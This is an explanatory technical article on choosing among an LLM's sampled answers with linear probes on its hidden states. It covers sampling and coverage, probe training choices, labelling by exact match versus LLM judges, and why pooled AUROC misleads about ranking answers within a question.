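# Reranking sampled answers with hidden-state probe scores

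## What it means to choose an answer with a probe

A language model asked the same factual question thirty times may well give five or six different answers. Reranking with hidden-state probe scores is a way to choose which one to return. A small classifier, the probe, uses numbers the model computed internally for each answer to estimate how likely that answer is to be correct. The system returns the answer with the highest estimate, without changing the model.

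Most of the evidence on factual questions comes from publicly downloadable models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The method needs access to a model's internals, which commercial services don't normally provide. The results may not carry over to much larger models.

### How one question gets several answers

A model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is drawn about three times in ten. Each step depends on the tokens already written, so one different draw can lead to a different answer.

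A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how far the draws stray from the favourite. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ these are the model's own probabilities. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three tokens. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so papers often write "temperature 0" to mean greedy decoding.

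Multiplying the token probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, its sequence likelihood:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Greedy decoding may not find the answer with the largest product, because it can't take back a token. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, give the example of a model that places the town of Tiztoutine in "the republic of Niger". Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom. Many African countries have names that begin with "the republic of", so those words are a likely continuation, but once the model has generated them, "Morocco" no longer fits. Azaria and Mitchell also point out that a truth often has many wordings, which split its probability between them. A wrong answer with only one natural wording can then be more probable than any one wording of the truth. In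 both cases, a correct answer may have a fair chance of appearing among several samples even though greedy decoding misses it.

### Hidden states and the probe

A model passes each token through a stack of layers before producing logits. Each layer outputs a vector of numbers for that token, called a hidden state. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell used, OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a three-token answer has 96 hidden states.

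No single entry of a hidden state comes with a meaning attached. A probe tests whether the entries taken together carry some particular piece of information, here whether the answer is correct. A linear probe does this in about the simplest way available: it multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For a vector of 4,096 numbers that makes 4,097 parameters to fit, and the usual way to fit them is logistic regression on answers that someone has already labelled correct or incorrect. The simplicity is deliberate. A probe this small can't look anything up or reason its way to an answer, so if it separates right answers from wrong ones, the hidden state must already have contained something that goes along with being right. (Whether that something is knowledge of the fact is another matter.)

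A model produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, so one has to choose which to probe. A common choice is the last token of the answer, where the hidden state can reflect the question and the complete answer. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces facts from training data to model outputs, defines its probe score similarly. It fits a separate logistic regression for each layer and keeps the layer whose probe does best on a set of development questions.

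### The procedure

With a trained probe in hand, answering a question $q$ takes four steps.

1. Sample $N$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ at a temperature above zero. These form the candidate pool.
2. For each candidate, read the hidden state $h(q, a_i)$ at the chosen layer and token.
3. Compute the probe score $s(q, a_i) = \sigma(w \cdot h(q, a_i) + b)$. Here $w$ holds the probe's weights, $b$ is its constant, and the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
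4. Return the candidate with the highest score.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give the scores for one real case, which they chose to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. They asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The model gives the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761. This makes it the greedy answer, because any answer with a total probability above one half must follow the most probable token at every step. The correct answer, "Volvo", has a probability of 0.012, which is enough for it to appear in a thousand samples. Reranking returns "Volvo" because the probe scores it highest, at 0.080, compared with 0.065 for "BMW Group", 0.024 for "BMW" and at most 0.028 for the other sampled candidates.

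All of these scores are far below one half. Read as probabilities, they would mean that every candidate is probably wrong, including the correct one. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a probe can select well even when its scores are very poor estimates of probability. Because the sigmoid never changes the order and $b$ is the same for every candidate, one could drop both and rank by $w \cdot h$ alone.

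### Baselines and coverage

The natural baseline for a selector is greedy decoding, because it generates only one answer and that answer is roughly what a user would have got without sampling and reranking.

Choosing a candidate at random from each pool gives an expected accuracy equal to the average share of correct answers in the pools. This can be well below the accuracy of greedy decoding, because sampling sometimes draws improbable tokens, and it was well below in all three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested. A selector must then make up that difference before it improves on greedy decoding, so a paper that compares its probe only with random choice makes the method look better than it is.

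The oracle is at the other end, an imaginary selector that returns a correct answer whenever the pool holds one. Its accuracy equals the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call this share coverage in *Large Language Monkeys*, and other papers call it pass@N. Something close to an oracle exists in programming and formal proof, where one can run the tests or the proof checker on every sample and keep whatever passes. There is no such checker for a question about who wrote an obscure novel, short of looking it up, and the probe is an attempt at a substitute.

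Coverage depends on the number of samples as well as on the model. If a single sample answers question $q$ correctly with probability $p_q$, and the samples are independent, the chance that a pool of $N$ covers the question is $1-(1-p_q)^N$. With $p_q = 0.05$, this chance is 19% for four samples and 79% for thirty. The expected coverage is the average of this chance over the questions. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) prefers the term "success rate" because "coverage" suggests that each question is either solved or not, when the result depends a good deal on which samples are drawn.

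No selector can return a correct answer from a pool that has none. So suppose there are $n$ questions, that the pools cover $c$ of them, and that the selector returns a correct answer on $k$. All $k$ must lie among the $c$, and

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{k}{n} = \frac{c}{n} \times \frac{k}{c} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection precision}$$

where selection precision is the share of covered questions on which the selector picks correctly.

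In an invented example, 60 of 100 questions are covered and the probe picks a correct answer on 45. Coverage is 0.60, selection precision is 45/60 = 0.75, and accuracy is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. Of the 55 failures, 15 are selection errors, and the other 40 are questions with no correct answer among the samples. A perfect selector would raise accuracy to 0.60, and so would raising coverage to 0.80 at the same precision. But precision would probably fall as coverage rose, because the newly covered questions would tend to have a single correct answer among many wrong ones.

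Selection precision can also make a selector look better than it is. Suppose every candidate is correct for 20 of the 60 covered questions. Any rule gets those right, even random choice. On the other 40, where the choice matters, the probe got 25 right, or about 63%. If a quarter of the candidates in those 40 pools are correct, random choice would get 10 of them right, for 30 correct answers overall and a selection precision of 0.50. The probe's 0.75 should be compared with that 0.50.

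Coverage is an upper bound on accuracy for selectors, but not strictly for greedy decoding, which does not draw from the pool. Greedy decoding can answer a question correctly even when none of the samples is correct, though this should be rare with large pools.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one before they used probes to do the scoring. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school maths problem and returned the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. Their verifier was a whole language model, fine-tuned on solutions labelled by whether they reached the correct final answer. With this verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had only had ordinary fine-tuning. Kadavath, Conerly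 and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had the model judge its own sampled answers instead of using a separate verifier. They asked it whether an answer was true or false and took the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True), as the score. They used this mainly to tell which answers to trust, and less to choose between answers to one question. Azaria and Mitchell then trained a classifier on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. On topics absent from its training data, it was right 71% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model, with half the statements true. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, and they proposed using it to flag or delete false statements. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Orgad and colleagues, combined sampling with hidden-state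 scoring, using a probe trained to detect errors to pick one of 30 sampled answers. Since then, Gekhman and colleagues have increased the number of sampled answers to a thousand, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) has compared the probe with a plain majority vote, and *HSRM* (2026) has introduced a hidden-state verifier designed for choosing among worked solutions.

### Accuracy and knowledge

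Reranking with a probe raises two questions. An engineer wants to know whether it improves accuracy enough to justify generating the extra answers. The second question, raised by Orgad and colleagues' title, is whether a model knows more than it states when a probe can pick out correct answers that the model would not have given.

Gekhman and colleagues make the second question testable by defining knowledge through ranking. For a given question and scoring method, they take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and count how often the correct one scores higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge when a score computed from its internals does better on this measure, by a clear margin, than any score computed from its output probabilities. This is hard to establish, because a study can only try a few ways of reading the outputs, and someone may later find a better one. *When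 Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that this has largely happened, and that most of the supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

The answers to the two questions can differ. A probe might raise accuracy by avoiding answers that are malformed or cut off, which requires no knowledge of the facts. In one experiment in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a selector that used only surface features, such as an answer's length, did about as well as the probe. The reverse happened with the Volvo B58. Gemma did not produce the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in any of a thousand samples. When Gekhman and colleagues added it to the candidates by hand, the probe scored it at 0.465, far above every other candidate. By their definition that counts as evidence that the model knew the answer, but reranking could not have returned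 it because it was not among the sampled answers.

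## How the probe is trained: which token, which examples, which objective

Training a probe requires choosing which hidden state it reads, which answers it learns from, which objective it is trained on, and how to decide which answers are correct. Most researchers have trained such probes to detect errors, which means telling right answers from wrong ones across a whole set of questions. Reranking only requires the right answer to score above the wrong answers to the same question, so a choice that improves error detection doesn't always improve reranking.

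### Which token to read

A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may answer "Hartford" and then write two more sentences about the city. Only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct, but a probe at the last token reads a hidden state from two sentences later, which may contain little information about the answer.

Orgad and colleagues measured how much this matters in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They let models write freely, trained a separate linear probe at each position and compared the probes by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are their results on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, for two open-weight models:

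| Hidden state read at | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Token before the last | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The exact answer is made up of the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, whatever the model writes afterwards. In the example it is "Hartford". When it covers several tokens, the table gives the result for the last one, which did better than the first. On trivia, moving the probe there from the last generated token added 0.14 for Mistral but only 0.02 for Llama. On arithmetic problems, the gain was large for both models (0.74 to 0.92 for Mistral and 0.82 to 0.95 for Llama). *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a later study of how models encode errors, used the exact answer tokens because of this result.

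The end-of-question row uses the hidden state from before the model has written any of its answer, so the probe's score can only reflect how likely the model is to get this question right. That score is useful for detecting errors, and for Mistral this position even beat the last generated token. It is useless for reranking because all thirty samples share the same question and therefore the same hidden state, which gives every candidate the same score.

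To find the exact answer automatically, Orgad and colleagues take the tokens that match the reference answer if it appears in the text. If it doesn't, as with most wrong answers, they show Mistral-7B-Instruct a few examples and ask it to copy out the short answer. They try up to five times to get a string that occurs in the longer text, and drop the question if they never do. A reranker in use would have no reference answer, so it would need a model to extract every answer. In a trial on 1,000 trivia answers, four models did this for their own outputs 95% to 99% of the time. Mixing the two methods also carries a small risk, because string matching finds the correct answers and a language model finds most of the incorrect ones. If the methods tend to stop at slightly different tokens, a probe could learn that difference instead of correctness.

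The problem mostly goes away if the model is prompted for a bare answer. Gekhman and colleagues told their models to return only the name. They then ran the question and answer through the model as though it had just generated that answer. This method can also score an answer the model never produced, such as "Volvo Buses". In early experiments, they instead prompted the model to check the answer, and the probe did about equally well on those hidden states.

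Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives the probe more token positions to use. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared seven positions and chose the last token before the answer begins. By then the chain of thought has often named an answer, so this hidden state can differ between samples, unlike the one at the end of the question. But the position was chosen because it was reliable across models, datasets and temperatures, and the study's main goal was a trustworthy estimate of confidence. Another position might be better for choosing between answers.

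### Choosing the layer

No theory predicts which layer will work best, so researchers usually compare the layers on held-out questions, as *LUMOS* does. These questions have to be separate from the final test set because the best of 40 layers on any set of questions comes first partly by luck, and choosing it on the test set would inflate the reported result.

Orgad and colleagues choose a layer separately for each token position and find that the middle and later layers usually work best. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports that the best layers are around 60% of the way through the model, at layer 24 of 40 in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and layer 20 of 34 in Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. Probes on layers near the output did worse on datasets they weren't trained on.

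The exact layer seems to matter fairly little for reranking. When the same study used each of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers in turn to pick answers, accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% on TriviaQA, and between 43.1% and 47.1% on a set of real search queries. It made even less difference whether the probe read the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) or only what one part of the layer had added.

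The metric used to choose a layer on the held-out questions may matter more. For reranking, the natural metric is how often the probe picks a correct answer from the sampled answers to each held-out question. AUROC over all the answers at once could favour a layer that mostly reflects how familiar the question is.

A probe can also draw on more than one token and layer. In a preprint on "trajectory probes", Yudin (2026) takes eight evenly spaced layers and computes the mean, standard deviation and final-token value of the activations at each. Yudin compresses each of these 24 vectors to 256 numbers and joins them, so the linear probe has 6,144 inputs.

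### Which answers to train on

The obvious training set is a collection of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues used one greedy answer per question, and *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used about one sampled answer for each of 10,000 trivia questions. Gekhman and colleagues argue that data of this kind may teach the probe the wrong thing. They sort answers by whether they are correct and by whether the model knows the answer to the question:

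| | Model knows the answer | Model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Known and correct | Unknown and correct (a lucky guess) |
| **Answer is wrong** | Known and wrong (a slip) | Unknown and wrong |

Models tend to be right when they have learned the answer and wrong when they haven't. In ordinary samples, a probe can therefore separate most correct answers from wrong ones by detecting whether the model has learned the answer, without using the sampled answer itself.

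Suppose a model answers half the questions in a training set correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that only distinguishes the questions that are easy for the model from the hard ones will agree with 90% of the labels. But it gives every sampled answer to a given question the same score, so reranking with it is no better than picking at random.

Some earlier studies paired the reference answer with an invented wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues warn that a probe trained on such pairs may learn to spot improbable answers instead of false ones, because the model would hardly ever produce most invented answers.

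Their own method, knowledge-aware probing, uses only questions whose answers the model probably knows. They treat a correct greedy answer as a sign of knowledge, since knowledge can't be observed directly, and use that answer as the correct example. For the incorrect example, they sample 200 more answers at temperature 2, have another language model grade them, and pick one of the wrong ones at random. They use a high temperature because a model that knows an answer seldom gets it wrong at ordinary settings. If none of the 200 is wrong, they drop the question.

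The training set had 2,000 questions, 500 each about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. A probe trained on 1,000 questions did nearly as well, so more data of the same kind would probably add little. Training questions that would give away test answers were removed. For example, a training question about whom Ann married, with "Bob" marked as correct, gives away the answer to a test question about whom Bob married. After the removal, nobody who was the subject of a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other.

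This recipe pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question and leaves out questions that greedy decoding gets wrong. Pairing alone should remove most of the shortcut, because anything that is the same for both answers cannot help the probe tell which one is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) builds pairs without excluding the questions that greedy decoding gets wrong. It samples eight answers per question at temperature 1, keeps the questions that have at least one right and one wrong answer, and draws one of each.

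That could be an advantage, because reranking can only improve on greedy decoding where the greedy answer is wrong. In knowledge-aware training, the correct answer is always the greedy one, while the wrong answer is sampled at a very high temperature and is probably much less likely. So the probe could learn to score likely answers higher, which is close to the fault that Gekhman and colleagues wanted to avoid. It evidently learned more than that, since it ranked "Volvo" above the far more probable "BMW" in the Volvo case. But it is hard to tell from the training design alone how much of its score follows likelihood.

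Gekhman and colleagues argue for knowledge-aware probing but acknowledge that they did not test it against the alternatives. Evidence from other studies is mixed. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained on ordinary samples, had an AUROC of 0.948 over all of Qwen3-14B's trivia answers but only 0.743 when ranking answers to the same question, which is the pattern Gekhman and colleagues warn about. But the probe that Orgad and colleagues trained on single greedy answers still chose better answers than greedy decoding did, so ordinary data has some use for ranking. Neither result shows whether knowledge-aware probing is better, because neither study also trained a knowledge-aware probe on the same model.

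### Logistic and pairwise losses

The usual objective is the logistic loss. Take an answer with label $y$ (1 if correct, 0 if not) and probe score $s$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{logistic}} = -\big[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\big]$$

An answer with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 if it is correct and 2.303 if it is incorrect. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss. A hidden state has thousands of entries and the training set may have only a few thousand answers, so the weights can easily fit the training answers by coincidence. Adding a penalty that grows with the size of the weights can limit this. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tried eleven penalty strengths and chose between them on held-out questions, as it did with the layers.

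This loss treats each answer separately, so any information that helps predict a label lowers it, including whether the model tends to answer the question correctly.

A pairwise loss compares two answers to the same question instead. The standard version is RankNet, from research on ranking search results. Write $z(q,a) = w \cdot h(q,a) + b$ for the score before the sigmoid, and let $a^+$ and $a^-$ be a correct and an incorrect answer to question $q$. Then

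$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(z(q,a^+) - z(q,a^-)\big)$$

The loss is small when the correct answer scores well above the incorrect one, and the scores' absolute level makes no difference. To see what drops out, split the hidden state into a part that depends only on the question and a part that also depends on the answer, $h(q,a) = u(q) + v(q,a)$. Then

$$z(q,a^+) - z(q,a^-) = w \cdot \big(v(q,a^+) - v(q,a^-)\big)$$

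Both $u(q)$ and $b$ cancel. If part of the hidden state encodes that the question is familiar, and that part is the same for both answers, putting weight on it can't reduce the loss.

The probe from the invented example, which detects only whether the model knows the answer, shows the difference. With well-chosen scores (0.9 for known questions and 0.1 for the rest), its average logistic loss is about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a probe that scores everything at 0.5, so it has learned a good deal by this measure. But its pairwise loss is 0.69 on every pair, the same as with all the weights at zero.

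The pairwise loss cancels only what is added equally to both hidden states. If familiarity also increases the difference between right and wrong answers, for example, that effect remains. The probe also learns nothing from questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. And because adding a constant to all the scores for a question doesn't change the loss, the scores no longer estimate the probability of being correct. They can be used to pick the best of thirty answers, but they are not a good basis for withholding all thirty.

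Some evidence suggests that the choice between pairwise and single-answer training matters. In Yudin's experiments, where a pairwise probe beat a majority vote on trivia questions, a classifier trained to label single answers could have the higher AUROC and still choose worse answers. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) found almost no difference on another task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. With a 2.6-billion-parameter model, a linear probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs after pairwise training and 60.8% after training on single replies, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

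These findings may be compatible. The second study trained one probe on 32,000 pairs and the other on 64,000 replies, presumably the same pairs split up. If so, each conversation supplied one preferred and one rejected reply, and neither probe could gain anything from features of the conversation alone, so changing the loss could improve little. This would suggest that having both a right and a wrong answer to each question matters more than the choice of loss. However, preference is a different target from factual correctness, and the result may not carry over to correctness probes.

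It is also possible to compare all the candidates at once. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, describe a listwise loss, which in the notation used here is

$$L_{\text{list}} = -\log \frac{\exp z(q,a^+)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp z(q,a_i)}$$

Any amount added equally to every score in the pool cancels here too. For their own system they use LambdaRank, which weights each pair by how much swapping the two answers would change the ranking's quality. Mistakes near the top count most, which suits a method that returns only the top answer. But their ranker uses five surface features, including an answer's length and how often it occurs, and no hidden states, so their results don't show whether a probe would benefit from the same loss.

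### Deciding which answers are correct

All these objectives need labels. The labeling method that takes the least compute is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference answer after minor cleanup. Everything it accepts is correct, but it rejects "Volvo" when the reference is "Volvo Buses". The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether the two answers mean the same thing.

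Gekhman and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B Instruct as the judge because it was larger than the models under test and came from a different family. Simple prompts weren't accurate enough, so they had the judge follow a sequence of checks. For a question about someone's spouse, the judge first checks that the reference answer is a person, then that the proposed answer is too. It then decides whether they are the same person, and double-checks if it decides they aren't. They marked 1,080 judgements by hand and used them to estimate the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts).

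| Question about | Exact match: recall | LLM judge: precision |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 19.5% | 96.4% |
| Author | 35.0% | 94.0% |
| Manufacturer | 18.6% | 90.8% |
| Record label | 39.6% | 100% |

Exact match has a precision of 100% by definition, and the judge's estimated recall was 100% for all four kinds of question, so exact match would mark 60% to 81% of correct answers as wrong. A probe trained on such labels would learn to give higher scores to answers that use the reference's wording, and a selector that returned a correct paraphrase would get no credit for it in testing. Overall accuracy hides this problem because wrong answers outnumber right ones by about sixty to one here, so even exact match agrees with the true labels at least 98% of the time.

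The judge's perfect recall is uncertain. Hand-marking found no mistakes among 540 rejections, which were half of the judgements checked. But the judge rejected about 311,000 answers to the spouse questions alone, and the authors estimate that only about 3,400 answers to those questions were correct. If the judge wrongly rejected just 0.3% of the 311,000, it would have missed over 900 more correct answers, and its recall on those questions would be around 79%. At that error rate, a check of 540 rejections would find no mistakes about one time in five. The authors expect the true recall to be slightly below 100%.

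Knowledge-aware probing uses exact match to select correct greedy answers and a judge to label high-temperature samples. Exact match has low recall, but this does little harm when selecting greedy answers because there are plenty of questions to draw on. On the high-temperature samples, it would label correct paraphrases as wrong.

Qwen3-32B, the grader in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, did about as well. An audit of 200 of its decisions found a precision of 98.7% (77 of 78) and a recall of 100%. The one mistake was treating two stadiums from the 2010 World Cup as the same place. In a separate check of 500 trivia answers, correcting the labels by hand moved the probe's AUROC only from 0.9621 to 0.9624. Despite the low error rate, the study leaves open the possibility that the grader and probe fail on the same obscure names.

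### Stronger probes

A linear probe has to use the model's hidden states as they are. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can change them by adding small trainable matrices to the model's layers while leaving the original weights alone. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained LoRA adapters together with a linear probe so that the earlier layers could learn to produce hidden states the probe could use. Their probes estimate the chance that a name, date or citation is made up, so a reranker would choose the answer with the lowest score.

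They also avoid having to pick a single token by scoring every token in the phrase and keeping the highest score. They do this because the mistake in an invented date such as "born in 2002" may be only in the last digits. Training includes a loss on the highest score, which pushes at least one token to score high if the name or date is invented and all of them to score low if it is genuine.

| Pooled AUROC | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
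|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Long answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Long answers, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.867 | 0.905 |

The adapters improved the score every time, by 0.035 to 0.047. On trivia with the 8B model, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which needs no training, scored 0.938, beating the linear probe but not the probe with adapters. Errors in the labels probably limit the results for long answers. A language model with web search produced these labels, and a human annotator agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 50. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the same labelling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged names and facts.

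Adapters also change what the model writes, unless training constrains them. Obeso and colleagues kept the 8B model's output probabilities almost unchanged by penalising any departure from the original ones, and AUROC on long answers fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. For reranking, one could instead sample from the original model and turn on the adapters only for scoring, but this requires running every candidate through the model again.

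Obeso and colleagues used their probes to flag invented details and to stop the model from answering when the risk was high, not to choose between answers to one question. The AUROC figures pool answers to different questions, so part of the improvement may come from better recognition of questions the model can't answer. How much a LoRA probe would improve reranking is still unknown.

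## Ranking answers to one question is not the same as spotting hard questions

The AUROC figures for LoRA probes, like most published probe results, pool answers to many questions, but a selector ranks answers to only one question at a time. A probe can therefore get a high AUROC from information that is useless for reranking.

### How a useless score gets an AUROC of 0.90

Suppose a model samples ten answers to each of two questions, one easy for it and one hard. Nine of its answers to the easy question are correct, but only one of its answers to the hard question is. A probe gives 0.95 to every answer to the easy question and 0.05 to every answer to the hard one.

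Pooled AUROC compares each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten wrong ones, which makes 100 pairs. Each pair in the right order earns one point, and each tie earns half a point.

| Correct answer is to | Wrong answer is to | Pairs | Scores | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | 0.95 against 0.05 | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
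| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | 0.05 against 0.95 | 0 |

The total is 90 points out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. Every pair within a question is tied, so the within-question AUROC is 0.50. Reranking with this probe is the same as picking at random, which gets the easy question right 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. A perfect selector would get both right every time.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use a version of this example in which the model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. If every answer to an easy question scores 0.95 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are correct, but they can't separate two answers to the same question.

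Conversely, a probe can rerank well despite a low pooled AUROC. Suppose another probe scores the easy question's correct answers 0.30 and its wrong answer 0.20, and the hard question's correct answer 0.80 and its wrong answers 0.70. Only 19 of the 100 pairs are in the right order, so pooled AUROC is 0.19, far worse than guessing. Yet reranking with this probe returns a correct answer to both questions.

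In the two-question example, 18 of the 100 pairs compare answers to the same question. That share shrinks quickly in a larger test. With fifty easy and fifty hard questions of the same kind there are 250,000 pairs, and only 900 of them (0.36%) are within a question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, write pooled AUROC as a weighted average of the two kinds of pair:

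$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs from the same question or from different questions, and $A$ is the share of those pairs ranked in the right order, with ties counted as half. In the paper's own maths and science data, 99.05% of pairs came from different questions. The best-performing score had an $A_{\text{same}}$ of 0.583, an $A_{\text{diff}}$ of 0.801 and a pooled AUROC of 0.799. Raising $A_{\text{same}}$ to 1.0 with nothing else changed would have increased the pooled AUROC by only about 0.004.

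Many studies test a single answer per question. Then $N_{\text{same}}$ is zero, and the AUROC doesn't measure ranking within a question at all.

### Probes that read only the question

The limiting case is a probe on the last token of the question, which gives every candidate answer the same score. How high an AUROC can it get?

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, let the model answer once at temperature 0, and marked the answer. Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. It takes the average hidden state over questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and the average over questions it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and measures how far a new hidden state lies along the line between them:

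$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. On trivia questions held out from training, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 across the six models. The same probe, trained only on trivia, reached 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in. It was close to chance on grade-school maths problems, at 0.50 to 0.60.

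So an AUROC of 0.8 on trivia is no evidence that a probe can choose between answers, nor is it good evidence that the probe has found something inside the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. These did better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, with a best AUROC of 0.85. The probe did better on new kinds of question. On the birth years of notable people, for example, it scored 0.68 to 0.83, while the text classifiers scored 0.58 to 0.72. This suggests that the hidden state holds information about what this particular model knows, but that information is about the question rather than any particular answer.

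Some clues in a question are cruder than its difficulty. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that the question type, such as short-answer or multiple-choice, is a strong hint about whether the model will be right. A detector tested on a mixture of question types could do well just by recognising the type.

One partial remedy is to train a question-only probe on the same data and measure how much a probe on the answer improves on it. In Orgad and colleagues' results on trivia, moving the probe from the end of the question to the exact answer raised AUROC by only 0.09 for Mistral and 0.06 for Llama. *HARISSA* (2026), which uses probes to choose a model size for each query, also found that the hidden state after the answer predicts correctness better than the one before it. The gap depends on the task. On a set of mixed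 reasoning tasks, where the question-only probe came closest to the answer probe, a classifier given just the text of the question had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.53, close to chance, on medical exam questions.

But the added AUROC doesn't measure ranking within a question either, because an answer can contain further clues about the question's difficulty. For instance, an answer of "I don't know" is a fairly clear sign that the question is hard, and a probe on the answer can raise its AUROC by detecting that sign. Comparing only answers to the same question measures the ranking directly.

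### Three ways to measure within-question ranking

Researchers have used at least three measures of how well a probe ranks answers to the same question, and all of them start from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to that question.

Within-question AUROC is ordinary AUROC worked out separately for each question. In the version that Zhou and colleagues use, a question's value is

$$\Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

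where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of a correct and an incorrect answer drawn at random from that question's samples. They then average over questions, leaving out those whose samples are all correct or all incorrect.

Taubenfeld and colleagues call their measure Within-Question Discrimination, or WQD. It puts the same-question pairs from the whole dataset together and takes the share in which the correct answer scores higher:

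$$\text{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \#\{\text{pairs for } q \text{ with } s^+ > s^-\}}{\sum_q \#\{\text{pairs for } q\}}$$

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge using a measure called $K$. For one question, $K$ is also the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, but it counts each distinct answer once, even one that the model gave 700 times. They then average $K$ over questions. (The full definition also averages over different wordings of each question, but their experiments used a single wording.) A stricter version, $K^*$, is 1 for a question if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of questions whose answers the score ranks perfectly.

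| | Within-question AUROC | WQD | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | Sampled answers | Sampled answers | Distinct answers, including the reference answer |
| Gives equal weight to | Each question | Each pair | Each question |
| Credit for a tie | Half | None | None |

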